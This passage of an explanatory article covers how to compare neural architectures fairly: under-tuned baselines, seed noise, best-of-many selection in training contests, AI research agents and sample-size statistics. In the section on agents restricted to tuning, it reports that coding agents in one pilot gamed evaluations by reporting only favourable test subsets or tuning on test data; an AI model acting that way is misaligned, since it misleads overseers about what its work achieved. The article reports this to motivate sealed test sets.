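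Pre-norm won over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, since its loss fell faster as the models grew. At larger sizes, its trials also clustered more closely near the best loss. Post-norm improved only slightly in this respect, and a second cluster of its trials remained at a worse loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that pre-norm is the better choice, partly because a design that is better in theory is still worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it. HybridNorm, a partly post-norm design, diverged in the Tencent experiments, which also suggests that post-norm is delicate.

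Whether pre-norm stays ahead beyond 134 million weights depends on whether the two designs share the same e, the loss that remains with unlimited weights and data. If they do, it stays ahead. If each has its own e, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually reaches a lower loss, at sizes that nobody tested. Both versions predicted the losses at 134 million weights about equally well, so the data don't show which assumption is better.

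A shared e is plausible if the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, which is the same for both designs. Separate estimates of e are also hard to trust. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent sets of trials, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, and the estimates of e were very different. The predicted win for post-norm could easily be an error of this kind.

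The case is a fairly easy test of the method because the accepted answer was already known. Someone comparing two new designs would see the same disagreement between the curves but have no accepted answer to check them against.

### Transformers and LSTMs on short words

Wiemerslage, Gorman and von der Wense (2024), in *Quantifying the Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks for Character-level Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, ran 200 random tuning trials each for an LSTM with attention and a Transformer. The tasks were converting a word's spelling into its pronunciation and inflection, for example producing "am" from "be" and the labels first person, singular and present. Earlier work had found that Transformers did better on tasks like these.

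| | Inflection, 8 languages | Pronunciation, 4 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, test accuracy | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| LSTM, test accuracy | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Transformer trials within one point of its best | 30% | 35% |
| LSTM trials within one point of its best | 45% | 64% |

The LSTM's lead in inflection comes mostly from two languages, Hungarian (5.1 points) and Romanian (3.1). In five of the other six, the models were within 0.7 points of each other, and the sixth had a test set of only 100 words. All trials used the same random seed. The safe conclusion is that the Transformer did not beat the LSTM.

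The most likely reason these results differ from earlier work is that the earlier LSTMs were too small. Most had fewer than 500 units per layer and some only 100, while the best inflection LSTMs in this search had between 1,088 and 1,920. Wiemerslage and colleagues also point out that the words are short, so a Transformer gains little from its direct access to distant positions.

The LSTM was also less sensitive to its hyperparameters. On inflection, its 150th-best trial still reached 97% of its best accuracy, against 75% for the Transformer. A researcher who tried only a few configurations of each would therefore be more likely to get a poor Transformer than a poor LSTM. Because of this difference, equal numbers of trials do not explore both models equally well, especially as the Transformer's search included more choices of depth and the number of attention heads. With 200 trials, though,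 dozens of Transformer configurations came close to its best score, so a longer search would probably not have changed much.

Tuning can also change conclusions outside leaderboards. Computational linguists train language models to study linguistic phenomena and human language processing, often with one arbitrary configuration per model. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, repeated three such studies, varying hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions about what the models had learned and could reverse the models' ranking.

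### A winner that changed twice

Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, tested a model that reuses the same weights many times instead of stacking separate layers. One block updates a fast state at every step, and another updates a slow state every few steps. Han compared a 12-step version, with 1.23 billion weights, with an ordinary four-layer Transformer with 1.28 billion. These are the validation losses in nats from three experiments:

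| Experiment | Hierarchical model | Ordinary Transformer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning-rate schedules | 4.284 | 4.562 | Hierarchical, by 0.278 |
| Fixed settings, three seeds | 4.896 | 4.697 | Ordinary, by 0.199 |
| Best of eight configurations each, one seed | 4.308 | 4.543 | Hierarchical, by 0.235 |

The learning rate can explain the reversals. Seed noise is too small to do so, with a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.009 nats for the hierarchical model and 0.004 for the Transformer. The three-seed experiment gave precise results for a poorly tuned hierarchical model, which used a learning rate of about 0.00004. In the search, rates near that value gave losses of 4.92 and 4.95, and 0.00015 gave the best result.

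The search still leaves the size of the lead uncertain. It covered only four learning rates and two warm-up lengths for each model, all with seed 42. The hierarchical model did best at the highest learning rate Han tried for it, so a higher one might do better. Elsewhere, Han lists four runs of this model with the same learning rate and warm-up as the winning run, and their losses range from 4.18 to 4.23. The winning run's loss was 4.31, which differs from those by roughly ten times the seed noise, so the runs probably differ in some other setting. The hierarchical model beat the Transformer's 4.543 in all five runs.

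These large models were very sensitive to tuning, with losses ranging from 4.3 to 5.7 across the hierarchical model's eight configurations. This fits Lourie and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fades only when data grows along with model size. They trained on 32 tokens per weight, while Han trained on fewer than one.

The paper's main claim is about a different baseline, a flat model that repeats one block without the slow state. At 1.22 billion weights it stayed near a loss of 7.6, about 3.4 nats worse than the hierarchical model. Changing the learning rate, warm-up and initialisation did not help a smaller version with 820 million weights. Han attributes the gap to the missing hierarchy, but failed training could also explain it. A flat model with 474 million weights did better than the larger ones, at 6.4, and the eight-configuration search did not include the flat design. In the 2021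 Google study of Transformer modifications, the Universal Transformer, also a flat design, trailed the ordinary Transformer by only about 0.2 nats.

Under-tuned baselines are a problem in other fields too. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, briefly re-tuned a network that predicts physical simulations. It beat both published baselines of its type on 15 of 17 tasks, with one seed and the same 12-hour limit per run. The benchmark's creators had presented those baselines as lightly tuned examples, but later papers treated them as serious competitors.

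Even with equal tuning, the winner can depend on whether the comparison holds data or training time equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations each for the optimisers Muon and AdamW, then ran both on five matched seeds. Muon did better on both language models for the same amount of data, while AdamW did better for the same training time. Cutting the search to a few configurations hurt Muon more than AdamW.

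### Whether equal loss means equal capability

Lourie and colleagues compare architectures by loss alone. They rely on earlier research which found that language models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. If so, a design that needs less computation to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the matching abilities. They checked this relationship by plotting their own models' accuracy on several multiple-choice tests against loss, and the pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line.

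The Tencent experiments of Zhao and colleagues contradict the general claim. The table gives results from their models with 1.2 billion weights. SSMax is a version of softmax that rescales the scores according to text length.

| Change | Validation loss against baseline | Accuracy against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 2.4% higher | 16.1 points lower |
| SSMax | 3.0% higher | 6.2 points lower |
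| AttnRes | 13% higher | 6.1 points lower |

SSMax and AttnRes have almost the same accuracy, although their losses are about 0.07 and 0.33 nats above the baseline's.

A gap of 0.07 nats is larger than SwiGLU's gain over ReLU, so some drop in accuracy was to be expected. But if accuracy fell in proportion to the increase in loss, at the rate measured by AttnRes, 0.07 nats would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of 6 or 16. A shared recipe that did not suit these designs would not explain the larger drops, because the relationship between loss and ability is supposed to hold for any hyperparameters.

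Zhao and colleagues limit their finding to changes to the output of attention. For changes to the residual connections, such as AttnRes and LayerScale, they found that accuracy fell about in line with the loss. When they retrained the baseline on different hardware, the loss changed by 0.015 nats and the average accuracy by only 0.01 points.

One possible cause is text length. Their sigmoid attention divides each weight by the sequence length in tokens, and SSMax multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that length. The models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and most test questions are much shorter, so attention may work on a different scale in the tests. Validation loss on text packed into 1,024-token sequences would not reveal this. This explanation is uncertain because the Tencent version of Softpick also depends on sequence length, and its accuracy rose.

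The two groups disagree less in practice than their claims suggest. Lourie and colleagues treat the link between loss and ability as an assumption to check on a few tasks each time, and such a check would have shown that this link failed for sigmoid attention at 1.2 billion weights. The check would be less reliable at the small sizes they recommend for experiments, because a model with 4 million weights does better than guessing on few tasks.

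## Training contests and AI research agents: picking the best of many noisy runs

Even when researchers tune both sides of a comparison fairly, they pick the best of many runs. Every score depends partly on luck, so this favours lucky runs. The problem grew in 2026, when public training contests drew thousands of entries and AI agents began to try hundreds of changes without supervision.

### How much luck the best run contains

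Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a model and none of them has any effect. The scores then differ only by seed noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, all n scores lie below z standard deviations above the mean with probability Φ(z)^n, by the same reasoning as in Dodge and colleagues' formula for the best of several tuning trials. The average best score is therefore

expected best = ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

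where φ is the bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The last column below uses a seed noise of 0.0036 nats, Sengupta's figure for a small Transformer.

| Useless changes tried | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0055 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0117 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.0139 |

An apparent gain of 0.009 is more than half the gain from RMS normalisation in the 2021 Google study. Rerunning the winner with new seeds shows that its gain came from chance, because the expected score of a rerun is the mean.

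In practice some changes help and others hurt. Suppose their true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the seed noise has standard deviation σ. On average, the real share of an observed gain is τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are both 0.0036 nats, the best of 100 runs looks 0.0128 nats better than the baseline. It is still the right run to pick, but on average only 0.0064 nats of that gain is real.

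Many searches work like a ratchet. The researcher keeps a change if its run beats the best so far, and builds the next change on top of it. If no change has any effect, the kth run is the best so far with probability 1/k, so n changes after a baseline run produce on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

false improvements, or about four for 100 changes. A real search can produce more. Right after a large real gain, the current best score comes from one fresh run, and the next useless change has nearly an even chance of beating it.

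### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests face this problem because entrants compete on small margins. In the NanoGPT speedrun (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, *Modded-NanoGPT*, 2024), contestants train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because a single run can reach the target by luck, entrants who claim a record must submit enough runs to show, at p below 0.01, that their mean loss is 3.28 or lower.

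If the seed noise σ is known, the mean loss of n runs has to be at least 2.33 × σ/√n below the target. For σ = 0.0036, that is 0.0042 nats with four runs and 0.0021 with 16. Entrants with a thin margin can still qualify, but they need more runs. The test covers the whole training program, so passing it doesn't show that each change helps.

The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in early 2025. Few of the steps came from a single kind of change. The second record, at 31.4 minutes, combined a tuned learning rate with a new way of encoding word positions. The fifth cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with ReLU², zero-initialised layers, QK-Norm and a padded vocabulary table. Some steps left the network unchanged, such as a software upgrade (13.1 to 12.0 minutes) and a smaller batch size (2.99 to 2.93 minutes).

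A later project, *modded nanogpt remixed*, helps separate the contributions by applying what contestants learned to a fairly standard 12-layer Transformer. That model reaches the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds with AdamW and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon. The well-tuned standard model with AdamW is 4.4 times as fast as the original 45-minute baseline, switching to Muon makes it another 1.7 times as fast, and all the other tricks in the three-minute record add a further factor of about 2.0. Tuning doesn't account for all of the first speed-up, because the standard model also has newer components than the 2024 baseline and probably runs on faster software.

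*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates that, over a later stretch of the contest, changes to the model, data handling and training settings saved about 19 seconds in total, and faster software saved about 9. The two largest single savings, four seconds each, came from changing the attention window and mixing batch sizes.

### Parameter Golf and its significance rule

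In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to get the lowest loss on a fixed set of web text with a model and code that together fit in 16 megabytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks.

According to a rules guide on the documentation site Mintlify, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show that gain at p < 0.01. Entrants could tune optimiser settings as much as they liked, and other people can benefit from a good learning rate. Anyone who searched for lucky seeds, which don't help other people, risked disqualification.

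It was unclear whether the required gain of 0.005 nats was per byte or per token. Another page of the Mintlify guide converts it to about 0.0072 bits per byte, which assumes nats per byte. Participants who discussed the records equated 0.000695 bits per byte with 0.00152 nats, which only works for nats per token, at about 3.2 bytes per token. In that case the required gain was 0.0023 bits per byte, about a third as large.

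The late records cleared neither bar. These are the last five on the leaderboard that OpenAI published, with the p-values it lists:

| Score, bits per byte | Main changes | Gain over the previous record | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0611 | Nine hyperparameter changes, better compression | 0.0004 | 0.188 |
| 1.0594 | Better weight compression, adjusted outputs | 0.0017 | 0.034 |
| 1.0586 | Longer context, retuned test-time training | 0.0009 | 0.063 |
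| 1.0576 | Context that grows during training | 0.0010 | 0.011 |
| 1.0565 | Word-sequence statistics, more data for compression | 0.0011 | 0.014 |

In test-time training, the model keeps learning during evaluation from text it has already been scored on. None of the five p-values is below 0.01. They also test only whether there was any gain at all, which is easier to show than what the rule required. The organiser who posts as cocohearts explains in *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (2026) that the late audit used a cutoff of 0.25. Under that cutoff, an entry exactly as good as the record holder has about a one in four chance of taking the record, and OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day at peak times.

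The organisers accepted the 1.0611 entry on thin evidence. Its first three runs scored 1.05989, 1.06125 and 1.06209, against a mean of 1.06145 for the previous record. The p-value was 0.325, and the organisers left the entry out. They let it in after another participant ran it three more times, which brought the six-run mean to 1.06076 and the p-value to 0.127.

The six runs had a standard deviation of 0.0009 bits per byte, or about 0.0020 nats per token. The simple baseline scored 1.22 and the winner 1.0565, a gap of about 175 standard deviations. Luck may have decided who held a late record, but it can't explain the overall improvement in the contest.

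### Matched seeds, and six entries at the deadline

A later entry, which arrived too late for that audit, shows a cheaper way to detect a small gain. It changed one learning rate and a few test-time settings in the 1.0611 program and used the same three seeds:

| Seed | 1.0611 program | Changed settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.05989 | 1.05906 | −0.00083 |
| 0 | 1.06125 | 1.06059 | −0.00065 |
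| 1234 | 1.06209 | 1.06130 | −0.00079 |

A test that treats the scores as six independent runs gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.23. But the seeds rank in the same order in both columns, and the difference between the two programs on each seed varies by only 0.00009, a twelfth of the spread between runs. A test on these differences gives a p-value of 0.0025. Matching seeds had not helped Abu Ayyash compare two versions of the Three-Phase Transformer, probably because those versions differed in structure, so the same seed had unrelated effects on them. Here the two programs were almost identical. The test accounts only for run-to-run noise, though, and the entrant may have chosen the settings because they suited this particular validation text.

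According to the discussion under cocohearts (2026), *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, the winning entry's author filed six variants minutes before the deadline. The variants applied three combinations of two settings to two existing programs. The author completed the runs after the deadline, closed five entries and kept the one that won. A rival objected that this was selection after the fact, and warned that anyone could file many variants and keep whichever did well.

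The author replied that both settings had already helped on another program, that six variants are too few to find a winner by luck, and that three of the five had closed because other people could not reproduce the program they were built on. The organisers accepted the entry.

Even with only six variants, picking the best can produce an apparent gain by chance. If all six were equally good, the best would beat their mean by 1.27 standard deviations on average. For means of three runs, with the spread above, that is about 0.0007 bits per byte, compared with the entry's gain of 0.0011. Multiplying the entry's p-value of 0.014 by six, to correct for the six variants, gives 0.08. Counting only the three variants on the reproducible program gives 0.04. The gain may well be real, but the published p-value overstates the evidence for it.

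### What won Parameter Golf

OpenAI says careful tuning of existing components produced some of the strongest results. Its example combined improvements from two or three earlier entries, then got a deeper model to work by using weight decay for Muon, a new initialisation for the word vectors and a schedule for the residual connections. OpenAI featured nine entries and classed only this one as training optimisation. Of the others, two compressed the weights better, two used the evaluation rules cleverly, and four introduced ideas about the model or the data, such as a tokenizer that stores capital letters separately. OpenAI picked the nine for variety, so they don't show how often each kind of change won.

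Most participants used AI coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to the current top-scoring entries. This spread good ideas quickly, but when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on it.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent runs training experiments by itself. The agent edits a training script, trains for exactly five minutes and checks the validation loss. It keeps the change if the loss fell and otherwise restores the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour.

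Garry's List reproduces a progress chart with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. If all 83 changes had been useless, about four would still have been kept by chance. Most of the kept changes were therefore probably real improvements, though the chart cannot show which ones. The first two kept were tuning changes that halved the batch size and lengthened the final decline of the learning rate. A smaller batch allows more training steps in five minutes, so part of its benefit may be specific to very short runs. As adlrocha notes in *Auto-research*, the agent also adapts the script to the particular chip, because a faster chip processes more text in the same time.

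In one overnight session, the agent lowered the loss from 0.998 to 0.970 bits per byte. It started from changes that had worked in an earlier session, some of them architectural, such as a ninth layer and a different pattern of attention windows. The new gains came mainly from weight decay and initialisation. The earlier session's gain from a learning-rate warm-up did not reproduce, and switching to seed 137 did not help either. Karpathy commented, "These things are fragile". An agent that is allowed to change the seed can improve its score by keeping the best-scoring run, without improving the model.

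In the best-known run, an agent spent about two days on nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Together, these changes also improved a 24-layer model and cut the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The improvement on the larger model is the most convincing evidence that some of the changes helped. If an agent keeps each change that beats the best score so far, it would keep about six of 700 useless changes by chance, but those would not speed up a different model. The result is weak evidence for any one of the 20, since a few could be useless.

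Fortune (2026) reports that critics saw this as little more than AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have done for years. Karpathy rejected the comparison in a Hacker News comment, arguing that the agent learns from earlier results and can rewrite any part of the code. But he agreed that, without more specific instructions, it currently defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning. A second round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours and included architectural changes, such as a skip connection and a gate that mixes in the previous token's vector.

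### Ten thousand runs at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search with a stricter check. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked for two weeks on a speedrun track that fixes the architecture and data. Contestants try to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible by changing only the optimiser, schedules, initialisation and other hyperparameters. A result counts only if it clears a statistical threshold that the organisers set to stop people from hunting for good seeds.

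The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took some 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude's record was 2,930 steps, with no change to the architecture. That is 2% fewer than the best human record of 2,990 and 16% fewer than the 3,500 steps the agents first set out to beat. In a later follow-up, Prime Intellect mentions a claimed record of 2,600 steps and says that work on the optimiser still produces the winning improvements.

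The threshold forced the agents to repeat their runs. At one point Claude had 31 runs supporting a claim of 2,950 steps, and Codex had eight supporting one of 2,949. The logs show one reseeded result that Claude dismissed as luck and another that the threshold blocked. Without the threshold, agents searching over 10,000 runs would very likely have reported some results like these as records.

The threshold did not stop useless components from accumulating in a valid record. Agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time from the final stack and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of Claude's lead over the human record, because some components were harmful. Only about 5% of all runs went to this kind of pruning.

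The agents also repeated a mistake common in architecture comparisons by not always retuning basic settings, such as the learning rate, when they tested a new optimiser. Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to drop some good ideas too early. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, and much of the loss reduction happens during that fall.

New ideas came mostly from people. In one phase the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and they found no improvement. After a restart, Claude adopted an important component, a variant of Muon, from public submissions. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, so the search was not fully autonomous.

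### When agents may only tune

If agents mostly tune, a tuning program should do nearly as well. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this outside language modelling in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave coding agents the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight H200 chips and 12 hours to improve it. On every benchmark, at least one agent improved the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.4% on average.

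In the study's pilot, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set or by using test data to choose settings. In the main study, the agent saw only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored its final model on a sealed test set, so a model that scored best on validation by luck would lose that advantage on the test.

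Hyperparameter tuning was the most common method, at 56% for Claude Opus, compared with 44% for changes to the model. Zhong and colleagues then ran the same agent on six benchmarks with only tuning allowed. It could run standard search programs over the existing settings but could not change the loss function, the architecture or any pretrained component. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model. The figures for the unrestricted agent are means and standard deviations over four runs.

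| Benchmark | Baseline in the original paper | Unrestricted agent | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Tuned | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | Not tuned | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | Not tuned | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | Tuned | 11.6 ± 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Tuned | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Tuned | 47.9 ± 19.6 | 4.6 |

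Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains, which is good evidence that agents do more than tune. The pattern also fits what happened to the LSTM on Penn Treebank. The original baselines for DART-Eval and TIDMAD used fixed hyperparameters, while those for the other four benchmarks had already been tuned, which left less room for improvement. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure of this.

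The other gains did not come from new architectures, either. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced an image detector with another well-known one, which nearly doubled the score on one of the two tasks. On PFDelta, it added a version of the benchmark's own error measure to the training loss, increased a loss weight and changed the learning-rate schedule. The PFDelta result depended on whether the agent found the key idea. Two of the four runs did and gained about 65%, while the other two gained about 30%.

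After an early success, such as a better activation function, agents often spent the remaining hours tuning seeds and learning rates around it. Zhong and colleagues wrote instructions that told the agent to review the literature first, try bold ideas before safe ones, and check every hour whether it was only tuning hyperparameters. With these instructions, Claude Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. They wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

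## How to design a comparison that can be trusted

A researcher has to decide what to claim before the first run, because each kind of claim needs a different experiment:

- The new design is better at fixed settings. Both models use one recipe, as in the Google and Tencent comparisons of Transformer modifications.
- The new design is better when both models are well tuned. This is what most papers mean by a better architecture, and it needs a separate search for each model.
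- The new design is better at scale. This needs results at several sizes, since a lead at one size can shrink or reverse at another.

A finding that one architecture beats another may also depend on the dataset. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained the same 500 image-recognition networks on nine datasets. The ranking on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, almost matched the ranking on photographs of insects (rank correlation 0.97). On pictures of power lines the correlation was −0.44, so the networks that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly.

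### Tuning, freezing and testing

Both models should get the same training text, tokenizer, validation set and compute. The researcher also has to say whether "the same compute" means equal tokens, arithmetic operations or time, because this choice can change the winner, as it did for Muon and AdamW.

Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, divides hyperparameters into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experiment measures. Nuisance hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each model to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, and each of them limits the conclusion. In an experiment on whether more layers lower the validation error, the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because the best rate generally depends on the number of layers. The activation function can be fixed if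 the researcher is willing to limit the conclusion to that function.

Both searches should use only validation data. They should also have the same budget, unless one model is clearly harder to tune and gets more trials, as post-norm did in the comparison with pre-norm. The search ranges may have to differ. For example, good learning rates for Adam and for gradient descent with momentum can be orders of magnitude apart. If the best trial lies near the edge of its range, as in Han's search for the hierarchical model, Google recommends widening the range and searching again.

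After the search, the researcher freezes one configuration per model. In *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) tested 16 combinations of model, task and search method, with 30 independent searches per combination and 30 trials per search. In every combination, the winning configuration's validation accuracy overestimated its test accuracy, and the gap grew as the search went on. Longer searches also sometimes replaced a configuration with one that did worse on the test set. The measure of this second effect can never be negative, so chance alone would produce some of it, but the growing gap is reason enough not to report the best validation score from the search.

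The frozen configurations then need new runs with seeds that the search did not use. The researcher scores them on the test set only once, after those runs.

### How many seeds to run

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats rerunning the baseline with new seeds as the experiment's control condition and compares it to measuring an object twice to find out how precise the ruler is.

Once the seed noise σ is known, a short calculation gives the number of runs. The gap between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it, because the observed gap falls below the true one half the time. A true gain 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of detection to 80%. Setting the gain δ equal to 2.80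 standard errors and solving for n gives

runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

To detect a gain of 0.005 nats with Sengupta's noise of 0.0036, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 × 0.0036² / 0.005² = 8.1, so nine runs of each model. The table rounds up in the same way:

| True gain in nats | Noise 0.0027 | Noise 0.0036 | Noise 0.0082 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
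| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The number of runs needed to detect a gain grows with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

The formula is too optimistic for very few runs because it treats σ as known. With three runs of each model, a t-test that estimates σ from those six runs requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 at the larger noise is then about 62%, and a fourth run of each model raises it to about 82%. With nine runs, the correction hardly matters.

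The noise figure is also often a rough estimate. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, the 0.0027 comes from five seeds, so a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0078. Detecting a difference of 0.005 nats might therefore take anywhere from two runs to nearly forty. More validation text would barely lower this figure, because removing the estimated error from the choice of the 204,800 validation sequences reduces it only from 0.0027 to 0.00267.

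Using a noise figure from another set-up is riskier still. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-weight model for up to 20 passes over a billion tokens, on three separately drawn pools of text. The standard deviation between pools was 0.0002 nats with a batch size of 32 and 0.0032 with a batch size of 256, a fifteenfold difference within one project. By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.005 nats would take one run of each model at the smaller batch size and seven at the larger.

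Very short runs can be far noisier. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured a version of Karpathy's autoresearch program on a small Apple computer, where a five-minute run allowed only 20 weight updates. Repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, about forty times the spread among the six Parameter Golf runs of the 1.0611 entry. Halving the depth setting, which also narrows the model in this version, gained about nine times the noise, and halving the batch size gained about three times.

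A few seeds are enough when the effect is large compared with the variation between seeds. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a "copy-paste" head to models with 135 million weights and compares them with the originals over three seeds. With full attention, perplexity fell from 16.33 to 15.83, a gain of 0.031 nats, while the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.02 perplexity points. With two other attention layouts, the gains were 0.053 and 0.033 nats. Three seeds are enough to tell whether these gains are luck, but not whether both sides were equally well tuned.

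### Vary everything that is arbitrary

Bouthillier and colleagues found that redrawing the data affects scores more than changing the starting weights or the data order. They also measured how much scores vary when tuning is repeated, running 20 independent searches of 200 trials with each of three search methods. On average, the final scores varied about as much as when only the starting weights changed. A comparison that tunes each model once therefore misses this variation, however many seeds it runs afterwards.

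Ideally, every repetition would include a new search. The cheap alternative is to tune once and rerun the result k times, but then all the runs share whatever was peculiar about that one search. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs that this sharing causes, then

variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

Only the first term shrinks as k grows. With ρ = 0.5, the mean of a hundred runs has about the same variance as the mean of two independent runs.

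"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends tuning the hyperparameters once, then varying every other arbitrary choice between runs, including the starting weights, data order, dropout and data split, which makes the runs less correlated. In its experiments, 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights were as informative as at most about two full repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter tuning. With everything except the hyperparameters varied, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours instead of 1,070. These results come from image, protein and BERT fine-tuning tasks, whose datasets are small enough to reshuffle. In pretraining, the closest equivalent is to draw a new sample of training text for each run.

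They then used the variances they had measured to simulate three ways of deciding whether a new model is better. They counted an improvement as real if the new model would beat the old one in at least 75% of random pairs of runs.

| Rule for declaring a winner | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs higher by two standard deviations | under 5% | about 90% |
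| High enough share of pairs won, over 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The second rule is poor because its threshold is too high. The threshold is two standard deviations, roughly the size of a typical published improvement, but winning 75% of pairs takes a true gain of only about 0.95 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. Fifty runs are enough to measure such a gain well, but the rule still rejects it. A t-test avoids this problem because its threshold falls as the number of runs grows.

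Under the third rule, the researcher computes an interval for the share of pairs that the new model wins. The whole interval must lie above 50%, and its upper end above 75%. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs of each model for this, which is practical for fine-tuning and small models but rarely for pretraining. Detecting a model that wins only 55% of pairs would take about 700 runs of each.

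### Pairing runs and reporting an interval

Varying everything between repetitions doesn't prevent the two models from sharing the same choices within one repetition. In a paired design, the first run of each model uses seed 1 and the same data order, the second uses seed 2 and another order, and so on. The analysis then looks only at the differences. If both models have noise σ and their scores on shared seeds have correlation r, then

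variance of one difference = 2σ²(1 − r).

With r = 0.9, a researcher needs a tenth as many runs. (Bouthillier and colleagues give the unpaired spread as the sum of the two standard deviations, which is too large, since it is the variances that add.)

Pairing helps most when the models are nearly the same, as in the late Parameter Golf entry, or when something they share, such as a hard batch of test questions or an unlucky sample of training text, affects both alike. Sharing a seed for the starting weights does little when the architectures differ, as with the Three-Phase Transformer.

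Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, because it can't hurt. That is nearly true with many runs, but with three, pairing can widen the confidence interval. Three pairs give only three differences from which to estimate the spread, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for six independent runs. Pairing three seeds therefore narrows the interval only if r, the correlation between paired scores, is above about 0.58. With ten seeds, the threshold falls to about 0.14.

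Yamaguchi and colleagues could afford only single runs for most settings, but they added two seeds for the 3-billion-weight configuration that mattered most to their conclusions. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on their benchmark average, and the gains on the same seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing the runs by seed gives a mean gain of 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1. Treating the six runs as independent widens the interval to about 1.3 to 2.3.

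An interval like this is more informative than bold type in a table, which marks only the best score. In the invented Penn Treebank example with five runs of each model, the new model's 59.8 would be in bold against 60.2. The interval for its gain runs from −0.3 to 1.1 points, so the new model might be slightly worse or usefully better, and the experiment was too small to tell. An interval from −0.05 to 0.05 would also be "not significant", but it would show that the change hardly matters.

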